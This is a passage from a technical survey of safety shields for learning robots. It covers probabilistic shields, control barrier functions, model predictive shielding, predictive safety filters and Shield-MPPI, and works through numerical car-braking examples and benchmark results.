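They first record how the other moving agents behave in small training environments and turn the counts into probabilities for each agent's next move. From these they build a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A *model checker*, a program that calculates exactly how likely a model is to break a rule, then assigns each action a a risk val(a). This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next ten steps if the robot takes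 action a and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if

δ · val(a) ≤ val(safest action),

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions have risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 2%/0.5 = 4%, so it blocks only the third. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it allows all three.

This rule always leaves the robot at least one action, but it does not limit how high the risk can be. If the only two actions have risks of 40% and 70%, δ = 0.5 allows both. If one action has no risk, the same shield blocks an alternative with a risk of 0.001%. Risks can also accumulate. val(a) assumes safe behaviour afterwards, but a learner may pick the riskiest permitted action every time. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered a fixed limit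 that would hold whatever the robot did later, but it could leave some states with no allowed action.

They tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The player gains 500 points for winning and loses 500 for getting caught. The results below are averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
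|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but it couldn't prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The researchers attribute this to the ten-step horizon. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately to save time, which may be another cause, because two ghosts can trap a player in a corridor that would be a good escape route from either one alone.

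In a simulated warehouse, researchers shielded a forklift only at the eight crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Its average score rose from −186 to 420, and its share of successful runs rose from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings brought little further benefit, so a shield may not have to cover every state to be useful.

The number of states limits where this method can be used. A full model of the classic PAC-MAN maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because each dot may or may not still be there. Leaving out the dots, which do not affect safety, reduces this to about 10¹². Even that was too many to check at once, so the researchers split the work for the largest maze into nearly 270,000 separate calculations, which took about five and a half hours on one processor core. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each into only ten values would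 also give 10¹² states, but the angles would then be 36 degrees apart, which is far too coarse for most work with an arm.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A probabilistic shield is unreliable if its probabilities are wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability with a range and require the shield to work for every value in it. Their shield also limits the probability of a violation over the whole run, so small risks cannot add up to more than that limit.

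The shield judges an action by tracking a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that the robot is still allowed. Before each step, the robot assigns a budget to each state that might come next, which must be at least the risk that even the safest behaviour from that state would carry. The shield allows the step if the expected budget afterwards is no larger than the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the range.

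Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 5% and is considering a shortcut. The shortcut leads to a crowded aisle with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to an empty one. Even the safest behaviour in the crowded aisle has a 20% risk of collision, while the empty aisle has none. In the worst case the shortcut needs a budget of 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so the shield blocks it. A shield that used only the midpoint of the range would calculate 0.2 × 20% = 4% and allow it. The robust shield would still let the robot choose between the shortcut and a risk-free detour with equal probability, because the worst-case risk is then only 3%.

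Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits stays within the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie in the ranges. They also prove that, under some further conditions, for every policy that is safe across the whole range, the shield permits one that collects nearly as much reward.

In their experiments, they sampled every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times and chose ranges that should all be correct with 95% confidence. Shields that used single estimates often exceeded the permitted risk when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within it but earned less reward until they had more data. In a slippery version of PAC-MAN, the smallest samples gave such wide ranges that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, too few to test a limit as low as 5% precisely, so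 the proof supports the method more strongly than the measured violation rates do.

The models were also small, with 4,624 states for PAC-MAN after removing the coins that the player collects. A physical robot could not safely sample every action in this way, which is a problem for shields that estimate the probabilities during learning.

### Control barrier functions

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a car's shield cannot list every state in a table. A *control barrier function* (CBF) uses a single function h instead, which is zero or positive in every state the robot may occupy. For the car, a suitable choice is

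h = d − v²/10,

the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. Researchers who work with CBFs usually call the states with h ≥ 0 the safe set. For the car these are only the recoverable states.

The shield allows an action if the next state satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

where γ is a setting greater than 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, the car may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step.

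A short induction proves that this keeps the car safe. Suppose h ≥ 0 at the start. If h ≥ 0 at some step, then (1 − γ)h ≥ 0, because 1 − γ is never negative, so the condition gives h ≥ 0 at the next step. Therefore h ≥ 0 at every step. Since v²/10 is never negative, h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0, so the car never passes the wall. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) sharpens the result for γ below 1. It repeats the inequality k times to show that h is still at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value.

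Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so h = 12 − 10 = 2. The shield acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.5, and the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². If the car holds an acceleration u for one step, its speed becomes 10 + 0.1u and its distance becomes 11 − 0.005u. Substituting these into h gives

h(next) = 1 − 0.205u − 0.001u².

The condition requires h(next) ≥ 1, which holds for every u from −5 (the braking limit) to 0. The proposed +2 would give h ≈ 0.59, so the shield changes it to 0 and the car continues at constant speed. If the planner keeps proposing +2, the shield makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s² in the next step and 3.7 m/s² in the step after.

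The setting γ determines how early the shield intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes 1 as the permissive extreme and values near 0 as giving early, damped intervention. With γ = 1, the shield would accept the car's +2, because any acceleration up to about 4.8 m/s² keeps h(next) ≥ 0. But if the planner asked for +2 again a tenth of a second later, the car would have to brake at about 2.1 m/s². With γ = 0.1, the shield would require braking at about 4 m/s² in the first step. All three settings keep the car safe if the model is exact, so the choice is mainly between smoother driving and more freedom for the planner.

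*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a CBF to have at least one available action that meets the condition in every state with h ≥ 0, so a function that is positive in safe states is not necessarily a CBF. The car's h passes because, under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, leaving h unchanged. Distance alone, h = d, fails because at 0.5 m from the wall and 10 m/s, h is positive but the car cannot brake hard enough to keep it positive for another tenth of a second.

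### Finding the nearest allowed action

If the planner's proposal u_plan fails the condition, the shield looks for the closest action that passes:

minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖²
subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state) and u within the robot's limits.

If the constraints are linear in u, this is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly. In continuous time, where the condition limits the rate of change of h, the constraint is linear for any robot whose action enters its dynamics linearly. In discrete time the constraint may be nonlinear, as it is for the car because of the −0.001u² term. If the car's acceleration stays between −5 and 5 m/s², dropping that term changes h by at most 0.025 m, so the shield can use the linear version with 0.025 m of extra margin.

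With several discrete-time CBFs, the search for the nearest action can become nonconvex, which *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to running it in real time. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) notes that most implementations of the continuous-time version solve it only at intervals. The robot holds each action while its state continues to change, so the continuous-time proof does not automatically cover the time between updates.

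The program has no solution when no available action satisfies all the constraints. With a true CBF and an exact model, this cannot happen from a state with h ≥ 0, but it can happen if the robot starts with h < 0. At 6 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car has h = −4. With γ = 0.5, the condition requires h(next) ≥ −2, but full braking only holds h at −4. A wrong model can have the same effect. On the wet road, which allows braking at only 3 m/s², even full braking from 10 m/s at 10 m from the wall takes h from 0 to about −0.4 in one step.

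Two constraints can also conflict. The car may have to brake hard to avoid the wall, but braking hard could cause a truck close behind to hit it. The solver then returns no action, so the engineer must choose a fallback in advance, such as braking as hard as possible, which is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

For the car, h comes from the stopping-distance formula. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a suitable h is hard to find for many systems, especially among moving obstacles. For example, an arm reaching around a person has no simple formula like this.

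Even a correct CBF shield makes the smallest change it can to the planner's current action, although a slightly larger one might prevent much larger changes later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the total future correction from each state. Their shield can then correct an action that the CBF would accept if the network predicts large corrections later. Every action must still satisfy the CBF condition, so safety does not depend on the network's accuracy. In a simulated quadrotor task with two obstacles, this roughly halved the total correction (the summed squared change to the actions) on average over 100 starting states.

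### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues divide shields by how they deal with unsafe actions. *Masking* restricts the planner to allowed actions. *Replacement* lets the planner propose any action and substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. *Projection* substitutes the allowed action closest to the proposal, as the car's quadratic program does.

Suppose the planner would spread its accelerations evenly between −5 and +5 m/s², but the shield allows only −5 to 0. With projection, half of the executed actions are exactly 0. If the shield replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking, half are exactly −5. If it replaces unsafe proposals with random allowed actions, the executed actions are spread evenly from −5 to 0. With masking, the planner chooses within that range from the start. All four versions keep the car safe, but they produce different driving and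 therefore different data.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a masking shield, which gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step, and a replacement shield, which can accept a ranked list of proposals from the learner and execute the first safe one. Using the ranked list preserves more of the learner's preferences than a fixed substitute would. The shield of Pflueger and Everett rejects an unsafe action and has the policy propose another.

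Masking is straightforward when the shield has only a few actions to check. With continuous actions, the shield has to describe the whole allowed set, which can be difficult. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the planner's actions to fit a smaller box inside the allowed set, but the box must have the same centre as the full range of actions. For a car whose actions range from −5 to +5, with −5 to 0 allowed, the only such box is the single action 0, so the car could not brake.

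Projection needs a measure of distance between actions and an optimisation at every step, while replacement can work with just a yes-or-no check and one action known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks. All three prevented violations, and replacement had the best average performance across five learning algorithms, though two small tasks are not enough to show which is best in general. In complex situations where the robot has too little time to compute the set of allowed actions, Krasowski and colleagues consider a trusted failsafe controller the only feasible source of a replacement action.

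## How does a shield check that the robot can still recover?

Most robots have no formula as simple as the car's stopping distance, but engineers often have a controller that can bring the robot to rest and a model that can simulate where this controller would lead from any state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) combined the two into *model predictive shielding*.

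### Simulating the way back

The shield needs a *backup policy*, a simple trusted controller that brings the robot back to an *invariant set*. Once the robot is in this set, the controller keeps it there. For the shield, every state in the set must also be safe. In the car example, the backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car is standing still and has not passed the wall.

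The shield checks each proposed action as follows:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. From the state it leads to, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without violating a constraint, execute the proposed action.
4. If it violates a constraint first, or the N steps run out, execute the backup policy's action instead.

The shield repeats this check at every step and returns to the planner's actions as soon as one passes, so a car that starts braking does not have to stop completely.

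Induction shows why this is safe. Here, a state is recoverable if the backup policy can reach the invariant set from it within N steps without a violation. This is stricter than the general definition because one particular controller has to succeed. The robot starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. From any recoverable state, if the proposed action passes the shield's check, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the check tests. If the action fails, the robot instead takes the first step of a backup run that will succeed. The rest of that run leads from the next state to the invariant set, so the next state is again recoverable. Every state the robot visits is therefore recoverable, and so safe.

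The proof requires the simulation to match reality exactly. Bastani assumes known dynamics without random noise, and sensors that locate every obstacle correctly. N doesn't affect safety, but if it is too small, the shield rejects safe actions. A car moving at 10.2 m/s takes just over two seconds to stop, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, N has to be at least 21. The computation grows only in proportion to N because the shield examines a single path, whereas the game-based shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have to consider every state in advance.

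### What each kind of shield costs the car

The car is again 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. This would leave the car 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 10.2²/10 ≈ 10.40 m. Full braking would still stop it with 0.59 m to spare, so model predictive shielding allows the action. The CBF rule with γ = 0.5 blocks it because the action would use more than half of the car's 2 m margin.

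The backup check gives the planner more freedom but makes the ride rougher. If the planner proposes +2 again, the car would need 10.82 m to stop and have only 9.96 m, so the shield brakes at the full 5 m/s². Full braking keeps the margin at 0.59 m, and another step of acceleration would use up more than that until the car has slowed to about 4 m/s. A planner that keeps proposing +2 will therefore trigger 1.3 seconds of full braking. The CBF rule would instead increase the braking gradually.

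The CBF rule keeps the car further from danger than the backup check only after the first step, when its margin is 1 m. The margin falls to about 0.5 m and 0.25 m in the next two steps, compared with 0.59 m under the backup check. Both shields also depend on an accurate model of the brakes. After its one step of acceleration, the car must decelerate at 4.73 m/s² or more to stop in time, so brakes 6% weaker than the model assumed would cause a collision.

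The backup check doesn't require finding a suitable function h, but it needs a simulation at every step and a backup policy that works from many states. If the policy works from only a few states, the shield is still safe but lets the robot do very little.

### A backup policy for an unstable robot

Unlike a parked car, a balanced pole falls over at the slightest disturbance. Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart has to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of upright.

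The backup policy for this task has two parts. Near the upright position, it uses a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard feedback controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics. Software then searches for the largest region around this position in which the controller's predicted remaining cost never rises from one step to the next. A state that starts inside this region stays below the cost limit at its edge and so cannot leave, which makes the region an invariant set. Further out, the policy uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to bring the pole back to this region. Because the shield simulates where the network leads every time, a badly trained network causes more interventions but doesn't invalidate the proof.

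The software can verify the region only if the dynamics are polynomial, and the cart-pole's are not. Bastani used a polynomial approximation, so the proof does not strictly apply to the experiment, although the approximation is probably very accurate this close to upright.

In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy never violated the constraint even without the shield, and the shield only reduced how far the cart travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded policy remained safe throughout. Without the recovery network, the shielded policy was also safe, but the cart barely moved because the shield kept the system within the small region around upright. The experiment shows that the shield can keep a policy safe in a situation it was not trained for. It does not test learning under uncertainty,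 because the shield had the simulator's dynamics from the start.

### Recovery under random disturbances

If wind or a rough surface disturbs the robot's motion, one successful simulation is not enough, because the next could fail. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) therefore simulates the backup policy many times, adding a random disturbance at every step.

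The backup policy plans a reference path to a nearby resting state and uses model predictive control to follow it. For each step along the path, the shield fits a box around all the simulated deviations from it. Together the boxes form a *tube*. The shield allows the action if the whole tube is in the safe set and its last box is in the invariant set. With enough samples, a real run will very probably stay in the tube too.

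This can take a great many samples. To save time, Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from simulations instead of proving that the robot stays in it. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without the shortcuts, the guarantee would have been weak. For a robot with four state variables and their 1,500 samples, their formula gives 95% confidence only that each box contains about 85% of outcomes. Each box may therefore miss about 15%, and over seven boxes these permitted errors add up to more than 100%.

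The experiments are better evidence than the guarantee. On a cart-pole and two simulated particles that had to avoid obstacles, the robust shield had no violations in 150 runs per task, though that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. A shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

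Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, do without the boxes. Their shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy K times, each with new random disturbances, and allows the action only if every run succeeds. If the true probability of failure were greater than ε, all K runs would succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴷ. The shield chooses K so that this is at most δ:

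K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = δ = 0.05, K is 59. For a car with variable brakes, the shield would simulate 59 stops and reject the action if the car hit the wall in any of them. If the true risk of a crash were 10%, all 59 stops would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

The number of samples grows roughly with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the tube. Bastani and colleagues estimate that at ε = δ = 0.05 on the cart-pole, their shield takes 0.39 seconds per step, while the earlier one would need 57 seconds to keep its guarantee. At ε = δ = 0.01, the estimates are 3 seconds and nearly 33 minutes. Even 0.39 seconds is too slow to balance a real pole, but the runs are independent, so a graphics processor could simulate them in parallel, as it does for MPPI.

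### What sampling can certify

Bastani and colleagues keep the total risk over a whole run at or below ε by shrinking the risk permitted at step t in proportion to 1/(t + 1)². The checks soon need too many simulations to be practical. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first check needs 114 simulations and the hundredth needs about 4.2 million. They expect practical systems to keep the permitted risk per step constant, which gives a guarantee for each step but not for the whole run.

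The samples also come from a simulator, so they measure only how often the backup policy fails under the disturbances the simulator includes. If it includes no wet roads, a million successful stops are no evidence that the car can stop on a wet road. The samples can also miss rare failures, since a disturbance that makes the backup policy fail once in 10,000 runs will usually not appear in 59 runs.

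No finite number of simulations can show that the robot will stay near its resting state forever, so Bastani and colleagues prove this part mathematically. Suppose that, without any error, the feedback controller would multiply the robot's distance from the resting state by at most α at each step, where α is less than 1. Disturbances and the error of the linear approximation can add at most Δ. A ball of radius r around the resting state is then invariant if

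αr + Δ ≤ r.

For example, with α = 0.9 and Δ = 0.02, a radius of 0.2 is just large enough. The ball can't be arbitrarily large, because the linear approximation gets worse further out and Δ grows. The proof requires a bound on the disturbances and on how sharply the dynamics can change. Bastani and colleagues had no such bound for two more complex simulated robots, a running half-cheetah and a four-legged ant, so they estimated the invariant set by sampling for these robots too.

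In another task, a simulated bicycle had to pass two obstacles. The unshielded policy always crashed eventually, while the shielded one never did. But in about half of the shielded runs, the bicycle stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in its way. In a second bicycle task, the robot detected walls with a laser scanner. The shield required the bicycle to be able to stop within the area it could see, which is a sensible rule for any robot without a complete map.

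### Searching for a safe continuation

A backup policy that only brakes can miss other ways to avoid a collision. At 11 m/s, the car needs 12.1 m to stop, so at 12 m from the wall the shield considers it lost, even if there is an empty lane beside it. A *predictive safety filter*, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed for reinforcement learning, searches for a safe sequence of actions instead of simulating a fixed controller. In its usual form, it solves

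minimise ‖u₀ − u_plan‖²
subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) for k = 0, …, N − 1,
every state x_k safe, every action u_k within the robot's limits, and x_N in an invariant set.

Here u_plan is the planner's proposal, f is the dynamics model, and x₀ is the current state. The robot executes u₀, and the remaining actions show that it could still reach the invariant set afterwards. If the car can swerve into the empty lane and stop there, the filter can count that as a recovery.

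If the solver finds no solution at the next step, the robot can follow the rest of the previous sequence, which remains valid if the model is exact. The safety argument is the same induction as before, with the stored sequence in place of the backup policy. This method needs no hand-designed controller outside the invariant set, and it corrects the proposed action only as much as necessary instead of switching to full braking.

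The filter's drawback is that it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and with nonlinear dynamics or scattered obstacles a solver may be slow or miss a solution that exists. Bastani gives this as a reason to prefer a backup policy, noting that earlier certification methods of this type focused on linear systems, for which the problem is tractable. Simulating a backup policy takes a predictable amount of time, even with nonlinear dynamics. A backup policy is probably the better choice for a robot with a good emergency controller, while the filter is more attractive when there are many ways to escape and no single controller covers them. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to a learned model, using confidence intervals around the predicted path and a terminal set to ensure that a safe action always remains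 available.

### A recovery that also serves the task

The filter finds the safe action closest to the planner's proposal, and the fixed backup policy brings the robot to rest. Neither method compares recoveries by how well they serve the task. If the proposal leads straight into an obstacle, either may leave the robot stuck in front of it, as happened to the bicycle.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss *recovery regret*. For a single state s where the shield intervenes, it is

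V*(s) − Q*(s, a_backup),

where V*(s) is the highest total future reward obtainable from s, and Q*(s, a_backup) is the total if the robot executes the backup action once and then behaves optimally. The recovery regret of a shield is the average of this difference over the states the robot visits, counting zero wherever the shield does not intervene.

Their method keeps the original check. If an action fails it, however, a planner looks n steps ahead for the sequence of actions that maximises

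R(s₀, a₀) + g·R(s₁, a₁) + … + gⁿ⁻¹·R(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + gⁿ·Q(s_n, a_n).

R is the reward for each step, and g (usually written γ) is the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q is the value function the robot is learning. It estimates all the reward still to come after the last planned action, so it covers what lies beyond the horizon, as a terminal cost does in MPPI. For example, if a puddle near the goal is too far away for the plan to reach, Q can still steer the robot around the other side of an obstacle.

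The original backup policy must be able to recover from every state in the plan. The robot executes the first action of the plan and checks the policy's next proposal as usual. If the planner finds no plan, the robot uses the backup policy. Safety therefore follows from the same induction, no matter how inaccurate Q is. With a planned recovery, the car could steer toward an empty lane while it was still able to stop in front of the wall, then overtake instead of stopping.

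Banerjee and colleagues plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. At each point, their planner samples ten actions and discards those that lead to unrecoverable states.

The policy also learns from each recovery. When the shield rejects an action, the program stores two records. The first pairs the rejected action with a large negative reward, and the second contains the action the robot executed, the reward and the next state. Training on both teaches the policy to avoid the rejected action and gives it an example of a better one. As the policy improves, Q also improves, which improves the planner's recoveries.

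### The bound on recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon gets longer. Let B be the largest error of Q among the states that the robot can reach in n steps, and let e be how far the planner's sequence falls short of the best one by the planner's own score. At any state where the planner chooses the recovery,

regret ≤ 2B·gⁿ + e.

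Q may overestimate the value of the end of the chosen plan by B and underestimate that of the best plan by B, which explains the factor of 2. Both errors lie n steps in the future, so discounting multiplies them by gⁿ. With more search time, e approaches zero if the planner would eventually find the best plan.

B also has to stay finite. One version of the theorem ensures this by assuming that rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. Another version allows an unbounded state space but limits how quickly Q and the true value function can change. Its bound is slightly weaker, proportional to n·gⁿ.

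For short plans, the exponential factor barely reduces the error. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a five-step plan still leaves 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of it, and halving it would take 69 steps. A small regret therefore depends mainly on an accurate Q, which the robot lacks early in training. The proof also compares the planner's choice with the best possible sequence, even if that sequence breaks the recoverability rule. If the best route includes a fast swerve during which the car could no longer brake in time, the planner has to reject it however long it searches, so the regret may not approach zero.

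### Benchmarks for planned recovery

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks with a five-step horizon. Eight of the tasks used four layouts in which the robot had to avoid moving obstacles or pass through the gaps in one or two rotating walls around a goal. Each layout had one version with a robot that could accelerate in any direction and one with a two-wheeled robot. The results below are from tests after training, averaged over five random seeds.

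| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, fixed backup | Interventions per episode, planned recovery | Return, fixed backup | Return, planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall | Any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls | Any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | Any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
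| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One wall | Two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two walls | Two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Planned recovery reduced interventions in every row, from an average of about 90 per episode to 21. The returns differ most where the fixed backup policy left the robot stuck. With thick walls and a robot that could move in any direction, the fixed backup kept pushing the robot back from the first gap, and in most runs the robot was still not getting through by the end of training. In many of these tasks, the fixed-backup shield intervened more often as training went on, because the robot learned to head straight for the goal and kept meeting the same obstacle. Planned recovery brought only small gains with a single wall, where the fixed backup already worked well.

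The five tasks without moving obstacles were easier, and after training neither shield had to intervene in any of them. Planned recovery did much better in two of these tasks, but the fixed backup scored slightly higher (85.1 against 81.2) in another, which involved driving an underpowered car up a hill.

Three learning methods that only penalised or limited violations had negative average returns in all eight harder tasks. They quickly learned policies that avoided both the obstacles and the goal. This is a good reason to use a shield when the robot has to pass close to danger, though a different penalty might have changed the results.

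The method performed much worse in the thick-wall task with a one-step horizon. It eventually performed equally well with horizons of five and nine steps, but reached that level sooner with nine. This fits the idea that once the robot has learned a good value function, that function can make up for a short plan.

Planning took 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. At 10 m/s, a car would travel 4 m in that time, so it would have to plan earlier or brake while it planned. The code was unoptimised Python on a single processor core, so a faster version is surely possible. The method also assumes a perfect model without random disturbances. Banerjee and colleagues expect that it could extend to random dynamics in the same way as the original shield, but they did not test this.

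### Inferring safety from a way back

All of these methods need someone to specify which states are safe. Pflueger and Everett try to avoid this by checking whether the robot could undo an action. Their shield simulates the action, then uses MPPI to search for a way back from the resulting state to the state before the action. If MPPI finds a route, the shield allows the action.

This check works only if failure is permanent, meaning that no action can take the robot from an unsafe state back to a safe one. For instance, a robot that has fallen into a sinkhole cannot climb out. If there is a route from the new state back to a safe state, the new state must therefore be safe. The robot starts in a state known to be safe, and each successful check adds one state to the chain of known safe states. If none of several proposed actions passes, the program ends the attempt and resets the robot.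 The robot could instead follow the stored routes back to its starting state.

MPPI will rarely reach the previous state exactly, so the shield accepts any route that ends within a set distance of it. Pflueger and Everett tested two settings of this tolerance with a simulated robot among 15 obstacles, comparing the shield's decisions with the true constraints over 300,000 short random runs. With a tolerance of 0.075, the shield wrongly rejected about 264,000 actions, many of them far from any obstacle. With 0.15, it wrongly rejected about 28,000, mostly close to obstacles. It never accepted an unsafe action at either setting, but it could with a looser tolerance, because a state close to a safe one may itself be unsafe.

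They then used the shield while training policies on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In a cart-pole task that rewarded leaning the pole close to its limit, an unshielded policy violated the constraint in 77% of training episodes. A method that trained a network to predict whether actions were reversible violated it in 35%. The MPPI shield had no violations, and its final reward was within 2% of the unshielded policy's. It also performed about as well as a shield with access to the true constraints.

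In the second task, the robot had to drive around a sinkhole to reach a goal. The unshielded policy violated a constraint in 4.6% of episodes. The MPPI shield again had no violations, but its final reward was 12% lower than the unshielded policy's. The MPPI shield scored higher than the shield with the true constraints (843 against 782), but the results varied so much between seeds that this difference may be due to chance.

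The method still needs outside knowledge, in the form of a simulator that predicts failures correctly and makes them permanent. In both tasks, a violation ended the episode, so the robot could never recover from one. If a simulated arm can bump into a person and then withdraw, MPPI will find the way back and the shield will allow the collision. The shield would also block many safe actions that are irreversible, such as dropping a part into a bin. Returning to an earlier state can also be difficult for a fast robot. A car moving at 10 m/s would have to stop, reverse and accelerate again to get back to the same position at the same speed, so a short planning horizon could make the shield reject ordinary driving on an empty road.

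## Can safety be built into the MPPI planner itself?

A shield usually checks an action after the planner has chosen it. MPPI simulates hundreds or thousands of paths before it chooses an action, so an engineer can also build safety into those simulations. The usual method, used in the AutoRally experiments, is to add a large penalty to every simulated path that hits an obstacle or leaves the track, so that the path counts for almost nothing in the weighted average. This is easy to program and often works, but it has weaknesses that a larger penalty does not fix.

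### Why a large penalty is not enough

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead of a robot that can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). Half of the good copies steer at −1 and half at +1, and all of them cost the same. Their average is 0, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle. Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, show that MPPI's average is the action u that minimises

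Σ_k w_k (u − u_k)²,

where u_k is the action of copy k and w_k is its weight. In this example the sum equals u² + 1, which is smallest at u = 0. The penalty affects only the weights, and nothing in the formula rules out an unsafe u.

A small difference in cost does not solve the problem. If the robot has to steer at 0.6 or more in either direction to clear the obstacle, the copies on one side need at least 80% of the weight. At temperature λ = 2, their cost would have to be about 2.8 lower than that of the copies on the other side. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to sampling from a single Gaussian, which represents separate safe regions poorly, and instead uses a sampling method that can keep several distinct groups of action sequences.

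A penalty also has no effect if every copy is unsafe. Suppose three copies all hit a wall, and a penalty of 10,000 raises their costs to 10,010, 10,012 and 10,020. MPPI subtracts the lowest cost before it computes the weights, so the penalty cancels out and the weights are the same as in the earlier example with costs of 10, 12 and 20. The robot then executes an average of three copies that all hit the wall. Every copy can be unsafe when a bump throws a car off its planned path, or before a tight corner that random steering rarely follows.

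Finally, the planner doesn't penalize collisions beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s is 9.6 m from a wall and plans one second ahead. A simulated copy that brakes at 1 m/s² travels 9.5 m in that second, so it ends 0.1 m from the wall at 9 m/s and receives no penalty. But the car needs 10 m to stop from its starting speed, so the crash is already unavoidable.

In *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) raised the collision penalty for a simulated racing car that used standard MPPI. The car drove more safely, but it still crashed when the penalty was very large.

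### Shield-MPPI

Their alternative, Shield-MPPI, uses a control barrier function in the cost of each simulated path and again in a repair step after the averaging. For a track of half-width w, they choose

h = w² − e²,

where e is the car's distance from the centreline, so h is positive on the track and negative off it. At each step of each simulated path, the planner adds the cost

C · max{(1 − γ)h(current) − h(next), 0},

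which is zero if the path meets the CBF condition and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

Suppose w = 2 m and γ = 0.1. A car 1 m from the centreline has h = 3, so its next h must be at least 2.7, which lets it move outward by up to 0.14 m in one step. At 1.8 m from the centreline, the limit is only 0.02 m. If a copy moves from 1 m to 1.2 m in one step, its h falls to 2.56, which is 0.14 too low, so it receives a penalty of 0.14C even though it is still 0.8 m from the edge. The planner therefore starts to penalise a path before it leaves the track, which partly makes up for a short horizon.

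The repair step starts from the averaged action sequence and adjusts its first few actions to increase

Σ min{h(next) − (1 − γ)h(current), 0}.

Each step adds zero to the total if it meets the condition and a negative number if it does not, so a total of zero means the sequence passes. The program calculates how the total changes with each action and adjusts the actions to raise it. The robot executes the first repaired action, but the next cycle starts from the unrepaired averaged sequence. The repair does not compare copies, so it can find a better action even when every copy is unsafe.

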